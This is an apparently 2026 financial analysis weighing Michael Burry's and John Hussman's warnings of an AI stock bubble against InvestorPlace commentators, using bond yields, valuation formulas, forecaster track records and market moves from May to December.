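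Nvidia's customers offered evidence from their own contracts. Sherwood News quoted Michael Intrator, chief executive of the AI chip rental company CoreWeave, as saying that one customer renewed a contract for more than 10,000 H100 chips two quarters early, at a price within 5% of the original. The H100 is the generation after the A100. Oracle was also earning revenue from older Nvidia chips.

A signed renewal at nearly the full price is good evidence that those chips had not lost their value when the first contract ended. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, however, so the renewal can't show what one will earn in its sixth year. The A100 is a better test of a six-year life, but heavy use doesn't prove that a chip is profitable, because an old chip needs more electricity than a new one for the same work. Both replies also came when AI companies wanted more chips than they could get. Customers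 who can't get new chips will pay well for old ones, but they might stop if new ones became plentiful.

### How long the profits might last

Neither accounting objection is large enough to make the profits of 2026 illusory. By the end of the earnings season, analysts expected the S&P 500 to earn about $355 per share over the next 12 months, according to Carson Group. At its March 2000 peak, the index stood at about 1,527 with a forward P/E of 24.4, which implies expected profit of about $63 per share. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, so expected profit in 2026 was nearly three times as high after inflation. In technology, where Burry's adjustment for stock-based pay matters most, margins are far wider than in 2000, according to Hussman's own figures.

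On May 20, Nvidia reported that quarterly revenue had risen 85% from a year earlier to $81.6 billion, including $75.2 billion from data centers. Two days later, in *The Heretic’s Guide to AI’s Stars Part III*, Burry (2026) agreed that the company was "benefitting from strong demand". But he objected that this demand came from a few large buyers, and that a phase of training and benchmarking AI models, which "will not last", was distorting it.

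He described the effect on suppliers as a bullwhip, in which small changes in demand grow as they pass along a supply chain. For example, a cloud company that needs 100 chips might order 120 to be safe. The chipmaker sees rising orders and commits to buying parts for 150. If the cloud company then finds it needs only 90, it stops ordering, and the chipmaker is left with parts it can't use.

Burry has said that Nvidia resembles Cisco rather than Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Cisco made real profits selling internet equipment during the dot-com boom. Its customers then cut their orders, and in 2001 it wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory. On this view, Nvidia's results can be free of fraud and still be a poor guide to what it will earn in 2028.

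Remsburg answered that the largest cloud companies had already pledged hundreds of billions of dollars for AI infrastructure over the next 18 to 24 months, which gave their suppliers "a known earnings pipeline". Signed orders such as Powell's are better evidence than an analyst's forecast, though a customer may still delay or cancel. A spending plan is weaker evidence than a signed order because the company can change it.

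Even firm orders account for only a small part of a stock's price. At a P/E of 33, two years of profit equal about 6% of the share price, or 12% if profit doubles immediately. The rest of the price depends on profits after the current orders run out.

Profits held up for the rest of the year. In the third quarter, the S&P 500's net margin was the second highest in more than 15 years, and the Magnificent 7's earnings grew more slowly than those of the other 493 companies, according to FactSet. Earnings growth therefore depended less on the largest companies than it had in May. However, companies beat earnings forecasts by the smallest amount since late 2022, and by less than when their results had impressed Remsburg. Two more good quarters are also only a short test of Hussman's argument, since he allows that high margins may last five or ten years before they fall.

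## Bond yields, AI spending and what could set off a fall

Jeff Remsburg's other argument against Burry was that a crash needs a trigger. Crashes "almost never happen simply because stocks are expensive," he wrote in his May article for InvestorPlace. An expensive market can keep rising for years, as it did after Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, warned of "irrational exuberance" in 1996. Remsburg thought Burry had no "credible near-term catalyst," so investors couldn't use his warning to decide when to sell.

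### The triggers Remsburg dismissed

Remsburg went through the likely matches and asked whether each would stop companies from spending on AI. He considered the hyperscalers' spending pledges for the next 18 to 24 months "baked into budgets, construction timelines, and supplier contracts". War with Iran would hurt airlines and drivers, but it wouldn't make Microsoft cancel a data center. Oil above $90 a barrel would reduce profits elsewhere. If the Federal Reserve kept interest rates high, home buyers and small borrowers would suffer, while the big technology companies would keep spending for fear of falling behind one another. He concluded that the suppliers of chips, buildings and power could count on their earnings through most shocks. Only higher bond yields worried him. (He also mentioned tariffs but never returned to them.)

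Shares in the hyperscalers' suppliers can fall even if the hyperscalers build every data center they have planned. A share priced at 45 times profit loses a third of its value if investors decide to pay only 30 times. Remsburg asked what could stop the spending, but share prices could stop rising for other reasons too.

Moneywise listed three possible triggers that Burry had named in recent posts: the fighting in Iran, the surge in oil prices, and stress that AI was causing in private lending. Remsburg answered the first two but not the third, which is the most closely connected to AI spending. Private lenders are investment funds that lend to companies directly, as a bank would. AI could hurt them by taking customers from software companies that owe them money, or by leaving them with loans on data centers that earn too little. Those losses would leave the funds with less to lend for new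 data centers.

By July Burry seemed to expect many small triggers. He wrote that the AI narrative "may die a death by a thousand cuts" and that he had seen only a few dozen cuts so far, according to the Miami Herald's *Michael Burry warns AI stocks may be nearing a painful turn*. In his view, the boom reinforces itself. Chip shares rise because hyperscalers spend, equipment makers' shares rise because chipmakers expand, and investors take every new spending plan as proof that demand will keep growing. If he is right, a disappointment anywhere in that chain could start a fall.

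Later events partly support Remsburg's view of oil. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index of all Nasdaq shares, gained 1.3% on December 1, even though reports of attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz raised the oil price by nearly 5%. But Remsburg treated several risks as separate when they affect one another. When the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% in September, Xinhua's *U.S. 10-year treasury yield hits highest level since 2007 amid inflation fears* (2026) named oil prices, the war, government spending and expected interest rate increases among the causes. By this account, oil and the war, which Remsburg had judged harmless to the AI boom, were helping to raise the yields he feared.

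The Federal Reserve also raised interest rates in September for the first time since 2023, according to Kiplinger's *Stocks Fall as Treasury Yields Hit New Highs*.

### How yields affect the value of a share

The ten-year Treasury yield is the yearly return from lending to the US government for ten years. Investors require a higher return from shares, which are riskier, and analysts call that required return the discount rate. If the yield rises and investors still want the same extra return, the discount rate rises by the same amount.

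A higher discount rate reduces the present value of distant profits most. At 8%, $100 due in one year is worth $92.59 today, and $100 due in 20 years is worth $21.45. If the rate rises to 9%, the first payment loses about 1% of its present value and the second loses about 17%. Fast-growing companies will earn most of their profits far in the future, so higher yields hurt their shares more than other shares.

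A simple formula gives the size of the effect:

price = cash flow / (discount rate − growth)

Here, cash flow is next year's payment to the owners, and growth is how fast that payment rises each year, forever. With 5% growth, raising the discount rate from 8% to 9% lowers the value of a share that will pay $1 next year from $33.33 (1 ÷ 0.03) to $25 (1 ÷ 0.04), a 25% drop. With 2% growth, the same increase lowers the value from $16.67 to $14.29, a drop of about 14%.

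The formula doesn't work when growth equals or exceeds the discount rate, so analysts can't use it to value a company like Nvidia from a year in which revenue rises 85%. They have to estimate its cash flows year by year until growth slows, but a higher discount rate still reduces the present value of the later cash flows most.

Higher yields also make bonds more attractive. In mid-May, the S&P 500's forward P/E was 21.4, so analysts expected companies to earn about $4.67 over the next year for every $100 of share price. A ten-year Treasury paid $4.58 a year per $100. Investors accepted nearly the same return on much riskier shares because they expected profits to grow, while the payments on an ordinary bond stay fixed.

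The effect on shares also depends on why yields rise. If investors expect more inflation, companies can probably raise their prices, so growth in the formula rises along with the discount rate and the share may keep its value. A rise in the real yield, the part above expected inflation, has no such offset unless the economy is also growing faster. Vizer (2026), in *10-Year Treasury Yield History*, found that the ten-year yield rose 0.90 percentage points in the year to December 4, and that the real yield accounted for all of it, while expected inflation over the next ten years fell. The 2026 rise was therefore the kind that should hurt shares most. The finding also casts some doubt on the idea that oil pushed yields up, at least through fears of lasting inflation.

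### Lango's scale and the path of yields

Luke Lango had given his newsletter's readers a scale linking the ten-year yield, then 4.58%, to falls in the stock market. The article gives no derivation for his thresholds, so the table compares them with the formula. The comparison assumes that the discount rate was 8% when the yield was 4.58% and that both then rose by the same amount.

| Ten-year yield | Lango's forecast | Formula, 5% growth | Formula, 2% growth | When the yield got there |
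|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4.5% | Small, short-term turbulence | Starting point | Starting point | Already there in May |
| 4.8% to 5% | Pullback of 5% to 10% | 7% to 12% lower | 4% to 7% lower | By mid-September |
| Above 5% | Correction of 10% to 20% | At least 12% lower | At least 7% lower | By mid-September |
| Above 5.25% | Bear market | At least 18% lower | At least 10% lower | By October 6 |
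| Above 5.5% | Crash of 30% or more | At least 23% lower | At least 13% lower | Not by December 4 |

A correction is a fall of at least 10% from a recent high, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20%. For yields up to 5.25%, the falls Lango predicted are about the right size for shares with 5% growth, if nothing else changes. A higher discount rate alone would not produce a 30% crash at 5.5%, but Lango also expected the economy to start to crack and analysts to cut their profit forecasts once yields rose above 5.25%.

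In the formula, prices fall steadily as the yield rises, so neither 5% nor 5.25% is a special level. In September, however, strategists at the bank Barclays called 5% "a historically important inflection point", beyond which yields had usually become a more lasting problem for shares. The BlackRock Investment Institute, part of the largest asset manager, kept its preference for riskier assets the same day.

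BlackRock looked right for three weeks. *GLOBAL MARKETS-US Stocks Fall as 10-Year Treasury Yield Hits Highest Since 2007* (Perwitasari, 2026) reported that on September 23 the yield jumped nearly 0.14 percentage points to 5.106%, its biggest one-day rise since April 2025, and stocks fell. Yet the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100 both closed at records on October 6. The yield closed that day at about 5.27%, the level at which Lango had forecast a bear market, and the next day it reached 5.286%, the highest in 24 years.

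Under the table's assumptions, a rise in bond yields from 4.58% to 5.27% should have cut the value of a share by 19% at 5% growth and by 10% at 2% growth. Prices rose instead, so investors either expected much higher profits than they had in May or had become willing to accept less extra return for risk.

Stocks fell after that, while yields were coming down. The 10-year Treasury yield was 4.927% on the morning of October 30, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Treasury Yields Slide After Economic Data, 10-Year Hits 4.927%* (2026). The next trading day, the Nasdaq 100 closed 10.4% below its record, as MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026) reported.

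The decline deepened on November 20, when the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, to more than 10% below its record (Troise and Veiga, *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, 2026). The Nasdaq 100 briefly traded more than 20% below its high (Inquisitr, *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off*, 2026). The 10-year Treasury yield had climbed back to about 5%, but around the time of the rout it fell 0.12 percentage points in a single session, to 4.92% (24/7 Wall St., *10-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.92%*, 2026). A sell-off can lower yields because investors who leave shares often buy government bonds.

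The Nasdaq 100 touched a bear market less than seven weeks after the yield passed 5.25%, which could count partly in Lango's favor, since higher yields may take time to affect prices. But his scale includes no delay, and the economic damage he expected had not appeared. Job openings in October were the highest since May 2024, US manufacturing expanded in November for the 11th month in a row, and third-quarter profits had held up.

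Lango's scale also predicted poorly at lower yields. The Nasdaq 100 fell 11% between June 2 and July 29, more than he forecast for a yield just under 5%, although the yield did not pass 5% until late summer. The yield was above 5% again on December 1 and 2, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), and AI shares were recovering on December 1.

### How firm the spending plans are

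Remsburg conceded that AI spending carried some risk, because very high yields "could eventually hurt the math behind data center loans". That risk exists only if some of the construction depends on borrowed money.

Moneywise reported in May that technology companies had at first covered their AI spending from their own cash flow but were increasingly taking on debt. Free cash flow is the cash a business has left after capital spending. If a company generates $100 billion in cash from its operations and spends $130 billion on data centers, its free cash flow is minus $30 billion, and it has to borrow, sell new shares or use its savings.

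By early July, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had raised $255 billion in 2026 by borrowing and selling shares, according to Axios figures that the Miami Herald cited. They planned to spend about $750 billion on AI data centers by the end of the year. The money they had raised equaled about a third of that planned spending, although they may have used some of it for other purposes.

Higher yields alone would hardly stop companies of this size from spending. Even if the whole $255 billion were debt, an extra percentage point of interest would cost them about $2.6 billion a year, or about a third of one percent of their planned spending. A smaller developer is more vulnerable to higher rates. If it borrowed $8 billion to build a $10 billion data center that earned $600 million a year after running costs, it would keep $120 million a year at 6% interest and only $40 million at 7%,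 and it would lose money at 8%.

Lenders' confidence probably matters more to the hyperscalers than the interest rate. At the start of November, Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, told MarketWatch that investors had long assumed that "all money spent on artificial intelligence was well spent". He said one of their bigger questions now was whether the borrowers would earn enough to repay their data center debts. If lenders also come to doubt this, a company with negative free cash flow may have to cut its plans regardless of the ten-year yield.

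Voters were another risk, which Remsburg's list did not include. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% on November 5, two days after the midterm elections, because voters had backed limits on data centers. Investors feared that Democratic gains would slow construction, according to Almazora (2026) in *Markets plunge*. A company with the money, chips and contracts for a data center can still fail to get permission to build it, though an election result doesn't cancel a project by itself.

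This doesn't mean the hyperscalers broke their pledges. An 18-to-24-month commitment from May 2026 runs until at least November 2027, and a half-finished data center is expensive to abandon. Remsburg may well be right about the spending, but he was wrong to expect it to protect the shares. They fell sharply in the sixth month of that period because investors doubted what the later months and years would bring.

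### Hussman's case that no trigger is needed

Hussman does not think a bubble needs a trigger to burst. He wrote in June that prices collapse once investors' expected returns fall to what shares can deliver at current prices. Few investors have to sell for this to happen, as his example of the dentist's Apple share illustrates. He also thinks that whether a pullback deepens or turns into a rally "often has nothing to do with specific news".

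The formula for share prices shows how this could happen. If the discount rate stays at 8% and investors lower their growth forecast from 5% to 4%, the value of the share drops from $33.33 to $25. A one-point rise in the discount rate would cause the same 25% loss, but in this case bond yields haven't moved, so someone who followed Lango's advice and watched the ten-year yield would have had no warning.

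The fall of October 2026 fits Hussman's account fairly well. The Nasdaq 100 was already in a correction on November 2, the day before the elections, and yields had been falling for most of the time since the index's record high. Sosnick attributed the fall to people "questioning some of the assumptions they made about AI". There was also some bad news, including a poor reception for the chipmaker Intel's results at the end of October. But one company's results seem a small cause for a 10% fall in the index unless they changed what investors expected from other companies.

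Hussman's account is hard to disprove, however, because nobody can observe investors' expectations directly, and he can attribute almost any fall to a change in them. He also cannot say when they will change. Remsburg's approach at least gives investors something to watch, although in 2026 the strongest warning sign from the bond yield came in the days around the market's record high.

It may be just as hard to tell when a fall has ended. On December 1, as AI shares recovered, Lango told Xinhua, "When bad headlines stop producing new lows, sellers are running out of ammunition." Three days later the Nasdaq 100 lost another 2.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026). One bad day doesn't refute him, but Hussman's June letter gives a more serious example of false relief. In July 2000 the *Wall Street Journal* looked back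 on the dot-com mania under the headline "What were we THINKING?", as though the damage were done, but by Hussman's figures the Nasdaq went on to lose 80% from there.

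## The commentators' records and what markets did after May 2026

Both sides of the May argument picked evidence from Burry's past that suited them. Burry began his long warning with the crashes he believes he predicted, and Jeff Remsburg, replying for InvestorPlace, listed calls that Burry had got wrong. The table combines the two lists and adds Burry's bets of November 2025. The results for those bets and for August 2023 come from *The End Is Nigh?* (Ponsi, 2026), a July column whose author owned Nvidia shares.

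| When | Burry's call | Cited by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Internet shares were in a bubble | Burry | The S&P 500 lost about half its value by October 2002 |
| 2005-2007 | US mortgage bonds would fail | Burry | They collapsed in 2007 and 2008 |
| 2017 | Index funds were inflating a bubble | Burry; InvestorPlace says he called shares overpriced | Shares rose another 20% before a serious correction |
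| 2019 | A fall was coming | Burry | The S&P 500 fell by a third in early 2020, as COVID spread |
| 2021 | Tesla shares would fall | InvestorPlace | Probably a loss for Burry |
| Mid-2021 | "Meme stocks", which online crowds had driven up, would crash | Burry | GameStop and AMC lost most of their value by the end of 2022 |
| January 2023 | "SELL" | InvestorPlace | The market rose about 19% that year |
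| August 2023 | Puts on the S&P 500 | InvestorPlace | The index was about 66% higher by July 2026 |
| November 2025 | Palantir and Nvidia would fall | Ponsi | Down more than 30% and about 5% by July 2026 |

Burry's call in 2000 is hard to check. Economist Writing Every Day's *Michael Burry’s New Venture Is Substack “Cassandra Unchained”* attributes the account to Burry himself with "As he tells it". He was then a hospital doctor who wrote about shares online. He opened his fund in November 2000, after the peak, and gained 55% in 2001 while the S&P 500 lost 12%, so he at least avoided the shares that were collapsing.

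The housing bet is much better documented, and it was early. Burry bought his first insurance contracts on mortgage bonds in 2005 and paid premiums on them for two years, while some of his clients tried to withdraw their money. He could wait because the contracts ran for years. Burry (2026), in *MEGA Trading Post/Short Thoughts Mash-Up June 2, 2026*, called it the only short position he had ever "massively" leveraged, and wrote that it came with "a fairly concrete timeline". Many borrowers had low introductory interest rates that would end on known dates, while the AI boom has no such schedule.

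### Burry's defence

Under the heading "About That Boy Who Cried Wolf", Burry wrote that he "had said nothing at all" the other times he supposedly called a crash, and that reporters had misread his regulatory filings.

Such mistakes are easy to make because large US fund managers, who must list their holdings every quarter, report an option at the value of the shares it covers. A put on 100 shares priced at $450 each appears as $45,000, even if it cost $900. In August 2023, Burry's filing listed his index puts at about $1.6 billion, many times what he could lose on them.

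Burry's next filing showed that he had closed those puts by the end of September. Remsburg wrote that Burry had to close them because the market kept climbing. But the S&P 500 fell about 4% that quarter, so Burry may have lost little or even made money, depending on when he sold.

His defence doesn't cover the January 2023 "SELL" post, which he wrote himself and publicly said was wrong two months later. It also doesn't cover his Tesla short, which he had announced himself. Tesla shares lost about 65% in 2022, after he had closed the bet.

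Burry also points out that he has kept most of his money in shares for almost his whole career. His crash calls are therefore a poor guide to his investment returns, though they are the right record for judging another crash call. The wrong calls were expensive for anyone who acted on them. An investor who sold in August 2023 would have needed the market to fall 40% from its July 2026 level to buy back at the price they sold for.

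### Hussman's record

Hussman's successes are easier to verify because he published the forecasts in dated letters. In March 2000 he wrote that technology shares would have to fall 83% for their price/revenue ratios to return to normal, and the Nasdaq 100 lost 83% by October 2002. In July 2007, three months before the market peaked, he warned that conditions resembled those before earlier crashes. His main fund lost about 9% in 2008, while the S&P 500 lost 37% including dividends.

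Hussman then missed the recovery. In 2009 he was worried about losses on the scale of the Great Depression and reworked his methods to survive them, which kept the fund hedged while shares rose. The fund lost money in most years of the 2010s. By December 2026 the S&P 500 was at nearly eleven times its March 2009 low, and he had called it overvalued for most of that rise.

This record fits his view that high valuations help little with timing. But two crashes are a small sample, and his 2017 forecast of a decade of poor returns has been badly wrong.

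### A comparable test for Navellier and Lango

Remsburg listed Burry's mistakes but no earlier forecasts, right or wrong, by his own colleagues Louis Navellier and Luke Lango. Counting correct forecasts would favor them anyway, because the S&P 500 has risen in about three of every four calendar years since the 1950s, and an editor who always says "buy" will usually be right without any skill. The same count would make someone who always says "sell" look bad, even though that person would have predicted every crash.

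The advice the commentators gave in May is a fairer test, because nobody could select it with hindsight. Lango called that month's drop a run-of-the-mill pullback, and he was right, as the Nasdaq 100 went on to set new records. He also told readers to hold AI shares with "patience and resolve", but his only guide to when to sell was his scale of bond yields, which worked poorly.

Navellier's rule was to "buy good stocks on dips". An investor who bought an S&P 500 fund during the late June dip was about 6% ahead in October and about 1% behind on December 4. The rule doesn't cover when to sell, so we can't tell which date to judge it by. Navellier's own picks may have done better or worse than the fund.

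### Greenspan and the choice of an end date

Remsburg used Alan Greenspan's "irrational exuberance" speech of December 5, 1996, as an example of a warning that came too early. Greenspan asked how anyone would know when irrational exuberance had pushed prices too high, but he didn't predict a fall. Many people have since judged the speech as a forecast anyway, and their verdict depends on the end date they choose.

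| Date | S&P 500 | Change since the speech |
|---|---|---|
| December 5, 1996 | 744 | |
| March 24, 2000 | 1,527 | +105% |
| October 9, 2002 | 777 | +4% |
| October 9, 2007 | 1,565 | +110% |
| March 9, 2009 | 677 | -9% |
| December 4, 2026 | 7,297 | +881% |

An investor who sold shares on the day of Greenspan's speech and bought short-term government debt would have seemed to have made a mistake in March 2000. By October 2002 that investor would have been ahead, because the debt had returned more than 25% and shares only a little over 10%, even with dividends. More than twelve years after the speech, the index was lower than on the day he gave it. Someone who stayed out of shares until 2026 would have missed a nearly tenfold rise.

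Remsburg stops at the peak of 2000, the most favorable date for his argument before 2007. A pessimist could stop in 2002 or 2009 with as much justification. The only way to avoid choosing a date that suits the argument is to set the end date before the result is known, and hardly anyone did that in May 2026.

### The market from May to December

The S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100 ended this period lower than they began it, after reaching records in between.

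| Date (2026) | S&P 500 | Nasdaq 100 |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | 7,398 | About 28,900 (mid-May) |
| June 26 | About 7,370 | Partway through an 11% fall |
| October record | Above 7,800 | About 31,200 |
| December 4 | 7,297 | About 26,900 |

The Nasdaq 100 gained about 8% between mid-May and October 6, then lost about 14%, and stood about 7% below its May level on December 4. The S&P 500 was down only 1.4% from May 8. The Nasdaq figures use estimated index levels for May and October, based on the index's rise since the launch of ChatGPT and on the price of QQQ.

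The first scare came in June, when SK Hynix, the South Korean maker of memory chips, said it planned to slow its AI memory business. South Korea's main share index fell 10% from its record within days. Ma (2026), in *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility*, reported on June 26 that the Nasdaq was heading for its worst week in more than a year. James Reilly of Capital Economics called the volatility "evidence of excessive froth". But the S&P 500 was within half a percent of its May 8 level.

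The second decline began after October 6. By the end of the month, the Nasdaq Composite had fallen 8% and Nvidia 13%, according to Kotlikoff (2026), in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?*. Alphabet lost 13% in two days after reporting that it had spent another $51 billion on AI in three months and planned to spend more. Investors sold Alphabet shares over the kind of spending that Remsburg had counted on, and Alphabet's suppliers' shares fell too.

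Anthropic's record share sale followed in November. On November 20, the day the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, Fortune described Wall Street in a headline as "split on whether this is the top". The decline was already six weeks old, and the sequence doesn't show that the sale caused it. A week later, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite were on track for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). Stocks rose on the last trading day but still finished the month down, according to Revell's *Stocks wrap up negative November on a positive note* (2026).

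Chip shares fell hardest. SMH, a fund similar to SOXX, fell from about $565 in mid-October to $486.75 on November 13. On November 20 a strike price of $380 was roughly 8% below the market, according to EconoTimes' *Investor Spends $93 Million on Puts Betting Semiconductor ETF Will Fall* (2026), so the fund was trading near $413. It had lost about 27% in just over five weeks, close to the 25% to 30% drop that Jonathan Krinsky had thought possible for the SOX in May. Krinsky had not said when the drop might happen, and SMH's fall came half a year after his forecast.

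Nvidia lost another 7.8% on December 4. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) cited reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. But more S&P 500 shares rose than fell that day, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Jim Paulsen had expected this kind of split.

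### What Burry did next

Burry changed his bets several times. Around October 12, he wrote that he had moved nearly all of them into two groups of puts, one on the Nasdaq 100 expiring in April 2027 and one on SMH expiring in June 2027. Duprey (2026) reports in *Michael Burry Says Stocks Could Peak Within 9 Months* that he kept his puts on Palantir and Oracle and closed everything else.

"Everything else" would include the SOXX puts with the $330 strike, so that bet probably ended three months before its January 2027 expiry. It may well have lost money. The QQQ puts he bought in the same weeks of spring had a $550 strike, and QQQ closed near $760 on October 6. A put with a strike that far below the market price and about three months left is worth very little. But Burry could have sold earlier, during the summer decline, and he hasn't published enough prices to show whether the bet lost money.

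In that October post, written less than a week after the Nasdaq 100 set its record, he expected a major peak within nine months. On November 12 he compared the October 6 high to March 2000, so he identified the top, if it was one, only after the index had fallen by a tenth. He wrote "Behold the bull-trap," meaning a rebound that tempts buyers before a further fall, and used the rebound to double his Nasdaq 100 puts. *Behold the Bull-Trap* (Tiarsmith, 2026) puts the new strike roughly 20% below the index.

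In June Burry had warned his readers that "one ought not double down in a short". The rule applies less strictly to puts. The November trade worked quickly, as SMH lost about 15% in the week to November 20. 钛媒体's *“大空头”投资者迈克尔·伯里减持英伟达看跌期权，锁定部分收益* reported the next day that he had sold half of his Nvidia and SMH puts at a considerable gain.

By November 24 he had sold three-quarters of his Nvidia puts, all of his SMH puts and half of the Nasdaq 100 puts expiring in April, according to 金融界's *“大空头”Burry最新持仓* (2026). He had also bought Nvidia call options as a hedge. He was still betting on a fall, but with much less money than two weeks earlier.

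The only evidence for any of these positions is Burry's own posts, which suggest that he made money in November by trading a decline that had already started. The puts he held in May were a different bet, on a decline that had not started, and his later profits don't mean he timed that bet well.

His advice to ordinary readers worked out better than the phrase "minutes before it happens" would suggest. Someone who sold a Nasdaq 100 fund in mid-May missed a gain of about 8% by October but had avoided a loss of about 7% by December 4. They could also have earned interest in the meantime.

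### Hussman and Lamont in November

Hussman remained as bearish as before in his November letter, published by Hussman Funds. He wrote that the bubble would "end in tears", with a loss of perhaps 70% "from current levels". With the S&P 500 near 7,500, a 70% loss would take it to about 2,250, where it last traded in the COVID crash of March 2020. He gave no date and wrote that he no longer cared which way the market went.

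He reported that his rule for short rallies had made him "constructive" about 20% of the time since he introduced it, and that this had been enough to do "quite nicely" since early May. The fund's average beta was negative over the period, so it would normally have lost money as shares rose between early May and his letter. If the results hold up, they are better evidence for the new rule than his tests on past data, but six months is a very short trial.

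Owen Lamont, who had argued against the bubble view in January, changed his mind. Fortune reported that by November 18 he put the chance that a bubble already existed at 70% and saw all four of his "horsemen", or signs of a bubble. The last to appear was heavy issuance of new shares. Since the start of June, SpaceX had raised $85.7 billion in its first share sale, Alphabet had raised nearly as much, and Anthropic had gone public.

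Lamont changed his view based on a test he had published in advance, so the change deserves more weight than one based on mood. By then the Nasdaq 100 had fallen by a tenth, so his change did little to help investors sell near the top.

A probability forecast can be scored by squaring its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of a bubble scores 0.09 if the boom proves to be one and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Scoring these forecasts first requires a definition of a bubble. Lamont's four conditions are signs of one, but they don't specify how far prices must fall afterwards to confirm it.

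### Which forecasts can be scored

Forecasts with a number and a date are the easiest to judge, and most of them came from banks and research firms. Capital Economics predicted in June that the S&P 500 would rise to 8,250 by the end of 2026 in a last "blow-off phase", then fall to 6,500 by the end of 2027. The index rose at least 6% from its late-June level but turned down earlier than the firm expected.

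| Forecast | Can it be scored? | Position on December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Burry: "much lower prices", after a rally of up to a year | Only loosely, because he gave no size | Nasdaq 100 about 7% below mid-May |
| Hussman: a loss of about 70% | No, because he gave no date | S&P 500 1.4% below May 8 |
| Tudor Jones: one or two more years and a rise of around 40% | Yes, by May 2028 | Open, with the Nasdaq 100 below its May level |
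| Navellier: buy good stocks on dips | No | Depends on the stocks and the dates |
| Lango: May's drop was an ordinary pullback | Yes | Right |
| Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank: S&P 500 at 8,000 at year-end | Yes | Needs a rise of 9.6% |
| JPMorgan (June): 7,800 at year-end | Yes | Needs a rise of 6.9% |
| Capital Economics (June): 8,250 at year-end | Yes | Needs a rise of 13% |
| Paulsen (June): a correction, but probably no bear market in 2026 | Yes | Right so far |

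Sette's rule is not in the table because it predicts nothing while the largest companies keep their premium. Remsburg's claim that no trigger was in sight is also hard to score because he never said how long "near-term" was. The market kept rising for nearly five months after he wrote.

Burry's forecast runs until about May 2027. A Nasdaq 100 at half its May 2026 level would clearly confirm it, a new record that month would clearly count against it, and a level 10% lower would be inconclusive. Paulsen's forecast has less than four weeks left. The S&P 500 would have to fall about another 14% to enter a bear market before the end of the year.
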